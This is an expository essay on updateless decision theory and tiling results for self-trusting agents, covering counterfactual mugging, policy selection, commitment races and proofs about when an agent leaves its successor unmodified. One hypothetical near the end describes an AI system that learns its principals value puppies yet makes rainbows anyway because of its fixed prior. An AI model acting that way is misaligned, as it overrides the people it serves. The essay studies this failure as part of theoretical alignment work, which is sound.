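At even odds, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, while refusing is worth nothing. The two policies are worth the same when $h$, the probability of heads, is $10/11$, so planning to pay is better unless you are more than about 91 per cent sure of heads. Once you have seen the coin land heads, $h$ is 1 and paying loses $10.

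With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever Omega's guesses about you are right more than 55 per cent of the time. If they are right with probability $q$, paying is worth $50q - 5$ and refusing is worth $50 - 50q$.

An agent that follows either of the two best-known decision theories, causal or evidential, refuses to pay. Causal decision theory weighs what an action would cause, and evidential decision theory weighs what it would be evidence for, but both use the probabilities the agent holds after seeing heads. Before the toss, the agent would therefore spend up to $45 on a device that forced it to pay.

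The engineer could face the same choice. Suppose a storm will hit either her valley or the next one, and the overnight simulation will show which. If it will hit the next valley, the neighbours will ask her dam's operator to hold back water, which would leave her town worse off by 10. If it will hit hers, they will send pumps worth 100, but only if they believe the operator would have held back water for them. On Monday she wants an operator who would help, but by Tuesday an operator who cares only about her town and knows the storm will miss it has no reason to help. The results on total trust don't cover this case because they treat each option's payoff as fixed by the facts, and here it also depends on what other people expect the operator to do.

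### Choosing without updating

For problems like this, Wei Dai designed *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, in which an agent acts as it would have committed to act beforehand. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, responds to an observation $o$ with

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a \in A_o} \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $A_o$ is the set of actions available after observing $o$, and $u$ measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. The expectation uses $p$, the probabilities the agent started with. A conventional agent would first update $p$ on $o$, but UDT 1.0 keeps $p$ unchanged and evaluates each action $a$ by how well things go on average if "when I see $o$, I do $a$" is true. In counterfactual mugging, it pays because the expected value is $45 for paying and $0 for refusing.

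UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time, so its choices across observations can be poorly coordinated. Demski and colleagues give an example with a red button and a green one. The agent presses a button, forgets doing so, is told that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If, on one turn, it assigns probability $g$ to pressing green on the other, then green is worth $10g$ and red is worth $5(1-g)$, so it presses red when $g$ is below one third. An agent that starts out expecting to press red can therefore press red twice and get $5, even though it knew the rules and could have had $10.

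Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big).$$

The button problem has four policies, one worth $10, one worth $5 and two worth nothing, and the agent picks green twice. Demski and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that neither version of UDT prefers to modify itself.

Choosing every action in advance soon becomes unmanageable. An agent that will see ten yes-or-no readings needs a table with 1,024 rows, one for each combination of readings. If each row has two possible actions, there are $2^{1024}$ possible tables, a number with more than 300 digits.

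### When the coin is a calculation

Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $10. If it is even, Omega pays $100 to any agent that would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that has not computed the digit, and has no reason to think that Omega picked it unfairly, should give each case a probability of one half. The expected value of a policy of paying is again $45.

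A successor can lose this $45 just by thinking, because once it finishes the computation, the other outcome is a mathematical contradiction. This can happen with the storm agreement because it depends on the output of the overnight simulation.

UDT as Dai wrote it gives little guidance here. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, points out that the simple models of updateless choice assume the agent knows all of logic and mathematics. Such an agent learns about the world but never gets better at reasoning, so one can treat the agent at the beginning of time as the only agent. It chooses a function from inputs to outputs, and all its later selves follow that function without thinking.

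When agents learn mathematics as well as making ordinary observations, the later ones are smarter than the first. The first agent cannot hold a policy that covers everything its successors may work out, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run. Garrabrant describes an agent that is updateless about logic as having to hand control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand, whereas one that is updateless about ordinary observations hands control to a simple policy that it understands.

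That is the engineer's position too, and Garrabrant groups the problem with making AI systems accept correction and learn human values. He adds that, in any solution, a single centre of control must govern both the earlier and later selves if they are never to conflict. That centre must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent, however powerful, must keep optimising on that centre's behalf. The post doesn't construct such an agent, but it shows that an agent making a plan for a smarter successor still faces the question of whether to trust it.

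The early agent can't plan for its successor just by adding rows for mathematical discoveries to its table. A distinction from Alex Appel (2024), writing as Diffractor in *UDT1.01*, helps explain why. Appel counts as an observation any data that affect what an agent does. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could have decided in advance how to react to it, and *unplanned* if it couldn't or didn't.

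Suppose the engineer plans for every possible set of rainfall readings by writing a table that assigns a gate setting to each. To fill in the table, she has to estimate things like how likely the crew is to come if she sometimes opens early. If those estimates had come out differently, she would have written a different table, so they are observations too, and no row covers them. She could add rows for each estimate she might make, but to fill those in she would need new estimates of how well they would work. At some point she has to act on the results of her thinking without having planned how to react to them.

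### Letting an early market choose how to use a later one

A practical compromise is for the agent to think for a while, then choose a policy that governs how it uses all its later thinking. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) does this with a logical inductor. The agent faces a series of decision problems, and for problem $n$ it has time to run the inductor up to day $n$. It first runs the inductor only to a much earlier day $m$, and chooses its policy then. If $m$ is the base-2 logarithm of $n$, rounded down, the agent chooses its policy for problem 1,000,000 on day 19.

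The agent has a list of candidate policies. Each is a program that takes the prices of day $n$ as its input and returns an action. One candidate takes whichever action the later prices favour, which amounts to complete deference to the later self. Another pays Omega whatever the later prices imply about the digit. The agent uses the prices of day $m$ to estimate how well each candidate would do, and selects

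$$\text{best} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x) \mid x \text{ is planned on day } m \text{ and the agent uses } \pi \text{ on } x\big),$$

where $U(x)$ is how well problem $x$ turns out. Finally it runs the inductor on to day $n$, gives the prices to the chosen policy, and does what the policy returns.

The formula refers to an unspecified problem $x$ because on day 19 the market may not yet trade sentences that mention a number as large as a million. The agent chooses a policy for all the problems it plans on day 19, which under this rule are problems 524,288 to 1,048,575. The policy can look up the actual problem number later.

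Two further devices help keep the estimates accurate. First, the agent sometimes uses a candidate picked at random, at times the early prices cannot predict, so that the market learns how policies turn out even if the agent would never have chosen them. Second, the list of candidates must grow slowly. With too many new candidates, the one with the highest estimate would usually be one the market had overrated. A trader can profit by betting against all the policies with estimates near the top, and this corrects the prices as long as the list is short enough for the trader to search. Demski doesn't work out the exact growth rate but thinks a suitable one probably exists.

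An agent using policy selection eventually pays Omega in logical counterfactual mugging if the digit is too hard for the market to compute by day $m$. The market then still assigns each case a probability of about one half, so the policy of paying has the higher estimated value.

Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is *more* capable than the predictor. Without policy selection, the agent computes exactly what the predictor did, treats the contents of the closed box as a known fact, and takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can foresee that the agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. With policy selection, the agent decides to take one box at an early stage that the predictor has enough computing power to reproduce, so the predictor fills the box. Similarly, the repair crew couldn't follow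 the operator's analysis of the flood simulation, but they could read a sealed order from Monday requiring him to keep the gates shut until noon.

Sometimes the right policy to set in advance is to refuse a demand. Suppose a reliable predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster is about to strike you, or you will pay on receiving the letter. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that you are safe. But if the disaster has a 1 per cent chance, people who would pay get the letter 99 per cent of the time and lose $990 on average, and the disaster strikes them as often as it strikes anyone else. An agent that picks its policy before the letter arrives can see this and will not pay.

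Demski also describes a problem that policy selection probably fails, and credits the ideas mainly to someone he names only as Sam. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses on one of its random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the early market had a proof that crossing yields 0. The agent would then cross only on random trials, so crossing would yield 0. The agent can therefore prove "if I can prove that crossing yields 0, then it does", and by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing yields 0. From then on it stays put. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted it in the comments. If the argument is right, an earlier planning day doesn't help, because the day still has to get later as $n$ grows, and the market eventually finds the proof.

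### Too early and too late

The plan depends on the choice of $m$. Early prices are largely arbitrary, so the plans based on them are too. Suppose that on day 19 the market puts 95 per cent on "odd" for one digit and 20 per cent on "odd" for another, only because of which traders happened to join first. The agent plans not to pay for the first digit, because 95 per cent is above the break-even point of 91 per cent, but plans to pay for the second. If the agent instead waits until the market can compute the digit, it learns whether it is in the case where paying costs $10, and if it is, it will not plan to pay.

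Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent that wants to keep its agreements about easier calculations has to plan earlier and so take wilder possibilities seriously. Only the long-run results are clear, and making $m$ grow more slowly postpones them. He calls the method a "dirty trick" because someone has to pick $m$ so that the market is sensible by then but hasn't yet learned what the agent would do better to ignore, and the method gives no rule for doing so.

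Readers suggested ways round this. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide then what to do about them. Demski answered that the initial prices would be too poor for the agent to recognise one. Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage in which an even earlier market determines how to use the day-$m$ market. Martín Soto, who later worked with Demski on this problem, replied that more stages give more protection against learning the wrong thing but make the earliest stage's decisions sillier.

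The policy is also fixed once chosen. It could include a procedure for evaluating other policies and copying them when they look better, but nothing requires the early market to select a policy like that. Demski would have preferred a system that could keep evaluating which policy to use, and doubted that this approach would lead to one.

### What the predictor holds fixed

It isn't clear what Omega imagines when it asks how an agent would act if a digit of pi were different. In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Appel examines the question with a *universal inductor*, roughly a logical inductor that sees no proofs and assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits. It learns about a subject from the part of a string it is given. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why such an inductor cannot treat a digit of pi like a coin flip. A short program can generate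 pi, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer description. After seeing enough digits, the inductor is therefore nearly certain of those far ahead.

Appel's Omega gives the agent $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 had the digit been 0. A logical-induction agent that knows the digit is 1 values the paying policy at almost $2 and adopts it, because it expects never to have to pay. If it knows the digit is 0, it values the policy at about −$1 and refuses. So it seems to collect the $2 without ever paying the $1.

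Whether Omega goes along with this depends on how it alters the agent in its imagined world. The inductor's traders compute pi in every efficient way, including disguised methods and ones that nobody has invented yet. To give the agent a false digit consistently, Omega would have to falsify all of those computations, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega changes only the obvious computations, an agent that relies on disguised methods still believes the digit is 1, so Omega concludes that it would pay and rewards it. An agent with the same policy that relies on the obvious methods believes the digit is 0 and gets nothing. Appel considers the problem unfair because the reward depends on how the agent computes, not on what it does.

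A second example involves no impossible mathematics. An agent faces the same $2 and $1 stakes on a random bit, and can first look at a clue that matches the bit 75 per cent of the time. If it ignores the clue and always pays when asked, it makes

$$0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = \$0.50$$

on average. If it pays only when the clue is 1, it makes $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1 = \$1.25$ in the half of cases where the clue is 1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of about $0.63. So it should look.

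That assumes Omega keeps the clue's actual value when it imagines the bit being 0. If Omega imagines the clue being 0 as well, it always concludes that the agent would refuse, so it never pays. The agent still hands over $1 in the one case in eight where the clue is 1 and the bit is 0, so it loses about 13 cents on average. It would do better to decide before seeing the clue that it will always pay.

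Appel concludes that the agent should learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined case, and only then choose its policy. This means an agent should use new information exactly when its predictors do. If the neighbours judge the operator from Monday's data alone, he should decide about their request from the same data, unless they repeat their assessment with the overnight rainfall readings, in which case he should use those too.

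This is more definite than "plan early, but not too early" because it ties the planning day to something outside the agent. But the operator would have to know how his predictors reason, and they may not all reason the same way. For example, the crew may rely on Monday's promise while the neighbours check the readings at six in the morning. Some predictors may not exist yet when he has to choose what to learn. Appel's proof that looking never hurts also uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to a logical inductor that is learning mathematics.

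### Knowing more and committing sooner

Soto came to believe that no general method gives an agent both the full value of new information and the full benefit of commitment, as he argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can choose an action that suits the fact. But anyone who can predict this dependence can exploit it, and the versions of the agent in different possible situations stop cooperating.

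The argument also works without Omega. Suppose two towns on one river are both at risk, and flooding the farmland of either would save both. If one town gives way, it loses 1 and the other loses nothing. If both give way, each loses 1, and if neither does, each loses 10. A town that waits to see what the other does will never lose more than 1, but if the other town knows this, it will refuse to give way. Suppose instead that the first town is 95 per cent sure that the other will give way. If it immediately and irrevocably refuses, its expected loss is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, which is better than a certain loss of 1. If both towns reason like this, both lose 10.

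Even thinking about the other town can put a town at a disadvantage, because it may conclude that the other will refuse and then feel bound to give way. Each town therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Soto and others call this a *commitment race*.

Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. That choice would itself depend on all the facts, so predictors would have the same power over the agent as before. If the choice didn't depend on the facts, the agent would have made it in advance and would therefore still be updateless.

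Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier decision theory prompted Dai's work, objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. It can learn anything, as long as it reacts as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and described the conflict more precisely as one over which actions should depend on which facts. An agent that could list every situation ahead might plan to use the digit of pi when a quiz host asks for it and ignore it when Omega asks for money. Such an agent gives up nothing, judged by its initial beliefs. It does worse if those beliefs were poor, and improving them takes the kind of thinking that may lose it the benefit of commitment. So Soto's conclusion holds for agents that must plan before they know what situations they will face. The engineer is one of these, but an agent with a complete and accurate list of situations would not be.

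Another commenter proposed that the agent always act on what it computes and be updateless only about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose the gains from agreements like the one about the storm, where the deciding fact is a program's output, but the commenter accepted that loss. Soto doubted that every other agent would be as restrained, and an agent that commits early about mathematical facts could exploit those that don't.

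A third suggestion was to make bullying leave the bully worse off than a coin toss would. If the towns had tossed a coin to decide who gives way, each would have expected to lose 0.5. A town that faces a committed bully could therefore refuse to give way slightly more than one time in twenty, which raises the bully's expected loss above 0.5. The town would then lose about 1.45 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by always giving way. Soto worried that the other side may have a different idea of fairness, and may punish anyone who resists on the basis of this one.

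### How long an old plan should bind

*Open-minded updatelessness* lets an agent revise its starting beliefs when it becomes aware of something it had never considered. The agent then follows the policy it now thinks it should have committed to at the outset. If the engineer's order to the operator overlooked a hospital on the flood plain, the operator would ask what the engineer should have promised the crew had she thought of the hospital, not what is best for him now that the crew has come.

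Demski defends a related compromise in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose Omega asks for $100 every week because of the same past coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. A UDT agent pays forever because its starting probabilities never change. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if a digit of pi were used instead of a coin.

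His stronger objection is that an updateless agent may shape its behaviour indefinitely around possibilities that a conventional agent would learn to dismiss. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent has to start by taking many strange possibilities seriously, such as a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega. A conventional agent could gather evidence against the lizards and then disregard them, but an updateless agent keeps giving them their original weight. One remedy Demski considers is for the agent to act at each moment on the beliefs it held some time earlier, with that earlier time steadily moving forward. The agent would keep recent agreements but eventually abandon old ones.

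Bargaining between the two possible outcomes of the toss gives a similar result. Suppose Omega will ask five times and the agent starts with $500. Nash's bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, here selects the plan that maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two outcomes.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if it benefits | Wealth if it pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
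| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Demski presents this as a toy calculation, but takes it as a reason to think that an agent can get some of the benefit of both commitment and learning. Soto answered that each single request still forces a choice between them. Demski noted that the two positions are compatible, since his was about a series of decisions and Soto's was about each one.

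An updateless successor may also fail to learn what its principal wants. In the comments on the same post, Demski describes an AI system that assigns equal odds to people valuing puppies and people valuing rainbows, and will find out which they value. Making what people value scores 90 if it is puppies and 100 if it is rainbows, and making the wrong thing scores 0. The table gives each policy's expected score under the system's original odds, first if people care only about what exists in their own world, and then if they care equally about what the system would have made in the other world.

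| Policy | People care about their own world | People care about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the updateless system does what its principals would want. In the second, it learns that its principals value puppies but makes rainbows anyway, because it still gives full weight to people who would have wanted rainbows everywhere, even though they turned out not to exist.

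## When will an agent leave its successor's decisions unmodified?

An agent leaves its successor alone when no change it could make looks like an improvement. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first agent does not prefer to do so. Suppose the engineer can set in advance, on Monday evening, how the gate controller will respond to a particular result of the overnight simulation. She trusts Tuesday's decision-maker in this sense if no such change looks better to her than leaving the controller as it is.

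This kind of trust depends on which changes are available. For example, an engineer who would never change the gate settings might still want to install a louder alarm.

An agent's properties *tile* if the agent does not prefer to change them in its later selves, so that they repeat through time like tiles across a floor. A property seldom tiles by itself. If the operator handles the gates safely only because he checks the river gauge, the habit of checking has to last too, and so does whatever maintains that habit. Tiling theorems therefore have to cover a whole description of an agent, including its beliefs, aims and decision rule.

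An agent may want to modify a successor even if the successor shares its aims and the agent can foresee its choice exactly. In an example from *Coherent Care* (2026), a small box always contains money, and a predictor called Omega may fill a large box. Omega fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one after seeing the large one full. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would take both because the money is already there, so Omega leaves the large box empty. Before Omega makes its prediction, such an agent would choose to modify itself to leave the small box. An updateless agent would leave the small box without being modified.

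Updateless agents are therefore the natural candidates for tiling. Earlier research studied agents that act only on proof, for which Löb's theorem is an obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gives a limited workaround, which is to prove that safety proofs will exist later. Demski and colleagues instead use agents that maximise expected value, and they describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

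### When one choice settles everything

In their model, self-modification is an action labelled with the later responses it overwrites. Each modifying action $a_m$ has an imitation $\hat a_m$ that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified, as when a robot pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. A policy $\pi$ that contains modifications has an *effective policy*, $\text{eff}(\pi)$, with the same outward behaviour and no modifications. If the engineer's policy is to program the gates to stay shut until noon, then under the effective policy she fiddles with the controller on Monday without changing its program, and keeps the gates shut herself on Tuesday.

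The first theorem assumes *Policy Fairness*, which means that only outward behaviour matters:

$$\text{if } \text{eff}(\pi_1) = \text{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_2).$$

As before, $p$ is the agent's starting probabilities, $u$ measures how well things turn out, and $\pi^*$ is the agent's name for its own policy. Every tiling theorem seems to need some assumption of fairness, because otherwise the world could punish agents that don't modify themselves. Demski and colleagues would call it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

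UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, and the proof that it tiles is now short. Removing modifications twice has the same result as removing them once, so any policy $\pi_m$ that includes modifications has the same effective policy as $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$. By Policy Fairness, the two are worth the same, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. It may be indifferent, so the theorem does not rule out a pointless modification.

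We can learn little about trust from this result, because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in one calculation, and the later self either looks up the answer or repeats the calculation. On Monday the engineer would already have worked out Tuesday's response to every possible simulation output, and so would not need to trust anyone to make the decision later.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set a stricter standard, the *Vingean principle*. It requires a tiling result to cover Vingean reflection, in which an agent trusts a successor whose actions the agent cannot predict.

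### Coordinating with oneself

UDT 1.0 comes closer to this standard because it chooses a response to one observation at a time, while unsure how it will respond to other observations. But that uncertainty can give it a good reason to modify itself.

The button problem pays $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose that on its first turn the agent thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of pressing green on the second. Pressing green is then worth $2 on average and pressing red is worth $4. If the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green next time, it does so, because that is worth $10. Without that option it would have pressed red, and if it had the same doubts on its second turn it would have finished with $5.

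The second theorem rules out such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Let $\sigma$ be the policy the agent actually follows. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every observation $o$,

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{if } \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \sigma),\\
&\text{then } \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi(o)) \ge \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \sigma(o)).
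\end{aligned}$$

If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good to the agent when considered separately. The button problem violates this condition because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but green looks worse than red on each turn.

If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a modifying action. Suppose it did at observation $o$. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy has the same value as the policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective version's action at $o$ must look at least as good as the modifying action. That action modifies nothing, which contradicts the supposed strict preference.

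Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem too. The agent trusts itself because they assume it never falls into this kind of trap, which is close to assuming that its decisions are good. The proof doesn't depend on the agent thinking about how it will decide.

### Trust from knowledge of the decision rule

The third theorem gives the agent such reasoning. Let $o$ be what the agent observes now and $\bar o$ an observation at which it will choose later, and write

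$$\begin{aligned}
V(a) &= \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a),\\
V(a, b) &= \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a \text{ and } \pi^*(\bar o) = b),\\
W(b) &= \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(\bar o) = b).
\end{aligned}$$

So $V(a)$ is the value of acting now, $V(a,b)$ is the value of a pair of actions, and $W(b)$ is the value of a later action considered by itself. Let $N$ be the actions that modify nothing. The proof uses two descriptions of the later action:

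$$J = \arg\max_b \max_{a \in N} V(a, b), \qquad R = \arg\max_b W(b).$$

$J$ is the later action in the best pair, and $R$ is the action UDT 1.0 will choose when the time comes. The quoted terms $\text{“}J\text{”}$ and $\text{“}R\text{”}$ are descriptions that the agent can reason about without knowing which actions they refer to. The theorem has five assumptions.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
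|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modifying action $a_m$ overwrites the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not another modification | $a_m$ sets $\pi^*(\bar o) = \bar a$, where $\bar o \ne o$ and $\bar a \in N$ |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying is worth the same as pretending to modify and then taking the forced action anyway | $V(a_m) = V(\hat a_m, \bar a)$ |
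| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "the later half of the best pair" at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that was | $\max_{a \in N} V(a, \text{“}J\text{”}) \ge \max_b \max_{a \in N} V(a, b)$ |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the later half of the best pair | $p(\text{“}R\text{”} = \text{“}J\text{”}) = 1$ |
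| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule | $p(\pi^*(\bar o) = \text{“}R\text{”}) = 1$ |

For any modifying action $a_m$, it follows that

$$\begin{aligned}
V(a_m) &= V(\hat a_m, \bar a)\\
&\le \max_{a \in N} V(a, \bar a)\\
&\le \max_b \max_{a \in N} V(a, b)\\
&\le \max_{a \in N} V(a, \text{“}J\text{”})\\
&= \max_{a \in N} V(a, \text{“}R\text{”})\\
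&= \max_{a \in N} V(a).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the engineer considers programming the gates to open halfway if the simulation shows moderate flooding. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth as much as only pretending to program them and then opening them halfway on Tuesday. She can do at least as well by replacing the pretence with the best ordinary action for Monday, and at least as well again by then replacing "halfway" with the best setting for Tuesday. Together, these replacements give her the value of the best pair of Monday and Tuesday actions.

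So far she has compared named settings. Faith in Joint Argmax lets her replace the name of the best setting with a description, "the later half of the best pair", without lowering her estimate. Action Coordination then lets her replace that description with "whatever looks best on Tuesday". She already knows that she will do whatever looks best on Tuesday, so supposing it doesn't change her estimate of an ordinary action on Monday. The modification is therefore worth no more than an ordinary action on Monday.

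This proof is consistent with the Vingean principle because the engineer never has to know which setting she will choose. But it still assumes coordination. In the button problem with a 20 per cent chance of green, the later action that looks best by itself is red, while the best pair is green and green, so Action Coordination fails. Demski and colleagues include an earlier version of the theorem with the stronger assumption that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The button problem always violates that assumption, since red is best if the other press is red and green is best if it is green. The final version allows the button problem if the agent is sure that it will press green on the other turn.

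The theorem also applies only to a successor with the present agent's starting beliefs and aims, because both decisions use the same $p$ and the same $u$. It doesn't cover an operator who cares less about the town than the engineer does, although the definition of trust still applies to him.

The Limited Self-Modification assumption is also strict. It excludes locking the gates at one setting regardless of what the simulation shows, because that would overwrite many responses at once. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this assumption considerably but not to remove it for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time, so it cannot learn how good such changes are. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), no longer treats modifications as a separate class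 of actions with certain effects. Instead, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as when an engineer accidentally resets the console while wiping it down. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

Fine-Grained Fairness may fail even when the gates behave identically, because UDT treats its own choice as evidence about the choices of agents that reason similarly. If the engineer programs the gates on Monday, her choice is evidence about other engineers who have not seen a simulation, whereas her successor choosing the same setting on Tuesday is evidence about people who have. If the town benefits when dams upstream hold back water, and the operators there reason much as her successor will, the same setting may be worth more if the successor chooses it than if she fixes it in advance. With the opposite correlation, fixing it could be worth more. Fine-Grained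 Fairness becomes harder to defend as the successor becomes more capable, because the successor has less in common with the agents who resemble its maker.

### Knowing how good a choice will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption about prediction quality. It requires that the engineer not underestimate how well Tuesday's setting will turn out, though she need not know what the setting will be. Suppose that on Monday she makes these estimates for the case where the simulation shows moderate flooding.

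| Tuesday's setting | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Shut | 40 |
| Half open | 70 |
| Fully open | 55 |
| "Whichever setting my calculation then ranks highest" | 64 |

The calculation will rank "half open" highest, but she has not run it, and she gives that result only an 80 per cent chance, with a 20 per cent chance of "shut". Her estimate for the description is therefore $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 40 = 64$. Programming the gates to open halfway is worth 70, so she modifies the controller to do what it would have done anyway. This would be a sensible precaution if the calculation really did go wrong one time in five, but here she makes the change only because she fails to see what her own decision rule implies.

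The button problem has the same difficulty. If an agent thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of pressing green on the other turn, it values green at $5 and red at $2.50. If it has the same belief on both turns, it will press green twice and earn $10 without any help. Yet on its first turn it would pay almost $5 for a device that forces it to press green on the second.

Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate of an unknown choice must be as good as if the choice were known. A chess player can often judge that she will find a good move, but the theorem requires her estimate for "the move I will find" to be at least the value she would give the best move if someone named it.

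The assumption does allow her to estimate a higher value. She may have good reason to if Tuesday's decision-maker will have worked out something that her Monday estimates average over. Suppose that opening the gates fully is worth either 90 or 20, with equal probability, and that the decision-maker will know which. He will then open them fully in the good case and halfway in the bad one, for an average of

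$$0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 70 = 80.$$

This is more than the 70 she can get by fixing any setting now. But she would also satisfy the assumption if she expected 80 out of vanity and the real figure was 50. An agent that overrates its successor can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for leaving it alone. Whether leaving it alone is wise depends on whether the estimate is accurate, which the theorem does not establish.

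The agent must also be able to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, because the assumptions place one expectation inside another. Christiano and others devised a framework in 2013 that allows this without contradiction, but no practical computer could use it. Logical induction is the obvious alternative, because a logical inductor already assigns prices to sentences about its own later prices.

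### A result for logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat has proved a tiling result for an agent that acts on a logical inductor's prices. Each day the agent chooses action 0 or action 1. A known program assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every infinite sequence of actions, and a finite number of initial actions is always enough to determine that value to within any desired margin. For each action, the agent estimates the value of its history so far followed by that action, then takes the action with the higher estimate.

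A long enough list of early actions nearly determines the total, so the effect of a single day's action must shrink over time. A guarantee that estimation errors tend to zero would therefore mean little, because the difference between the two actions' effects also tends to zero. Eisenstat scales up this difference each day so that it does not vanish.

Let $B$ be any efficient program that outputs actions, and let $k$ be a fixed number of days. Write $G_n(B, k)$ for the magnified gain that the agent expects on day $n$ from letting $B$ choose for the next $k$ days and then choosing for itself again. The result is

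$$G_n(B, k) \lesssim_n 0,$$

which means that any positive expected gain tends to zero. In the long run, the agent sees no advantage in handing over a fixed number of days to a program of this kind.

The proof is by induction on the number of days. For a single day, the traders can work out what $B$ will do, so following $B$ means taking a particular action. The agent already takes the action it values most, so it values its own choice at least as highly as $B$'s. For two days, suppose the agent follows $B$ today. Tomorrow it will value its own choice at least as highly as $B$'s, by the one-day case. By the theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues on expected future expectations, its estimate today matches its expectation of tomorrow's estimate, so it can adopt that opinion now. Only today's choice to follow $B$ remains, and the one-day case covers it. The same argument extends to any fixed number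 of days.

The proof relies on an assumption much like Faith in Joint Argmax, namely that the agent's estimate for "whatever I do" approaches its estimate for the particular action it values most. On an ordinary day the market tends to enforce this. If "whatever I do today" were priced below the best named action, a trader could buy the first, sell the second, and profit when the agent took that action. So in this limited case, the agent's faith in its own choices, which Demski and colleagues had to assume, follows from the fact that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

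But an environment can be built to break the link. Suppose it predicts which of two actions the agent will take, then gives 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent expects 0 from "whatever I do", but it can't tell which action will get 0, so it values each named action at about one half. The assumption also has to hold for histories in which $B$ chose some of the past actions. These histories never happen, and the trade that keeps prices in line on ordinary days depends on what the agent actually does. Eisenstat's proof assumes that the agent's estimates are good in these cases too, and that they become good at a predictable rate.

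### Why the result does not extend further

Alex Appel, who wrote up the proof, examined how each step fails under more general conditions. The most serious restriction is that $B$ must be "blind", meaning it cannot use the inductor's own prices or take input from its surroundings if simulating those surroundings would take too long. The agent can compare itself only with programs whose actions it can work out in advance. In the dam example, the engineer would learn not to replace her Tuesday self with a fixed timetable. But the result does not cover replacing her with a better controller that reads the simulation, which is the kind of successor she might want. Appel concludes that a proof of this sort avoids almost everything that makes tiling hard.

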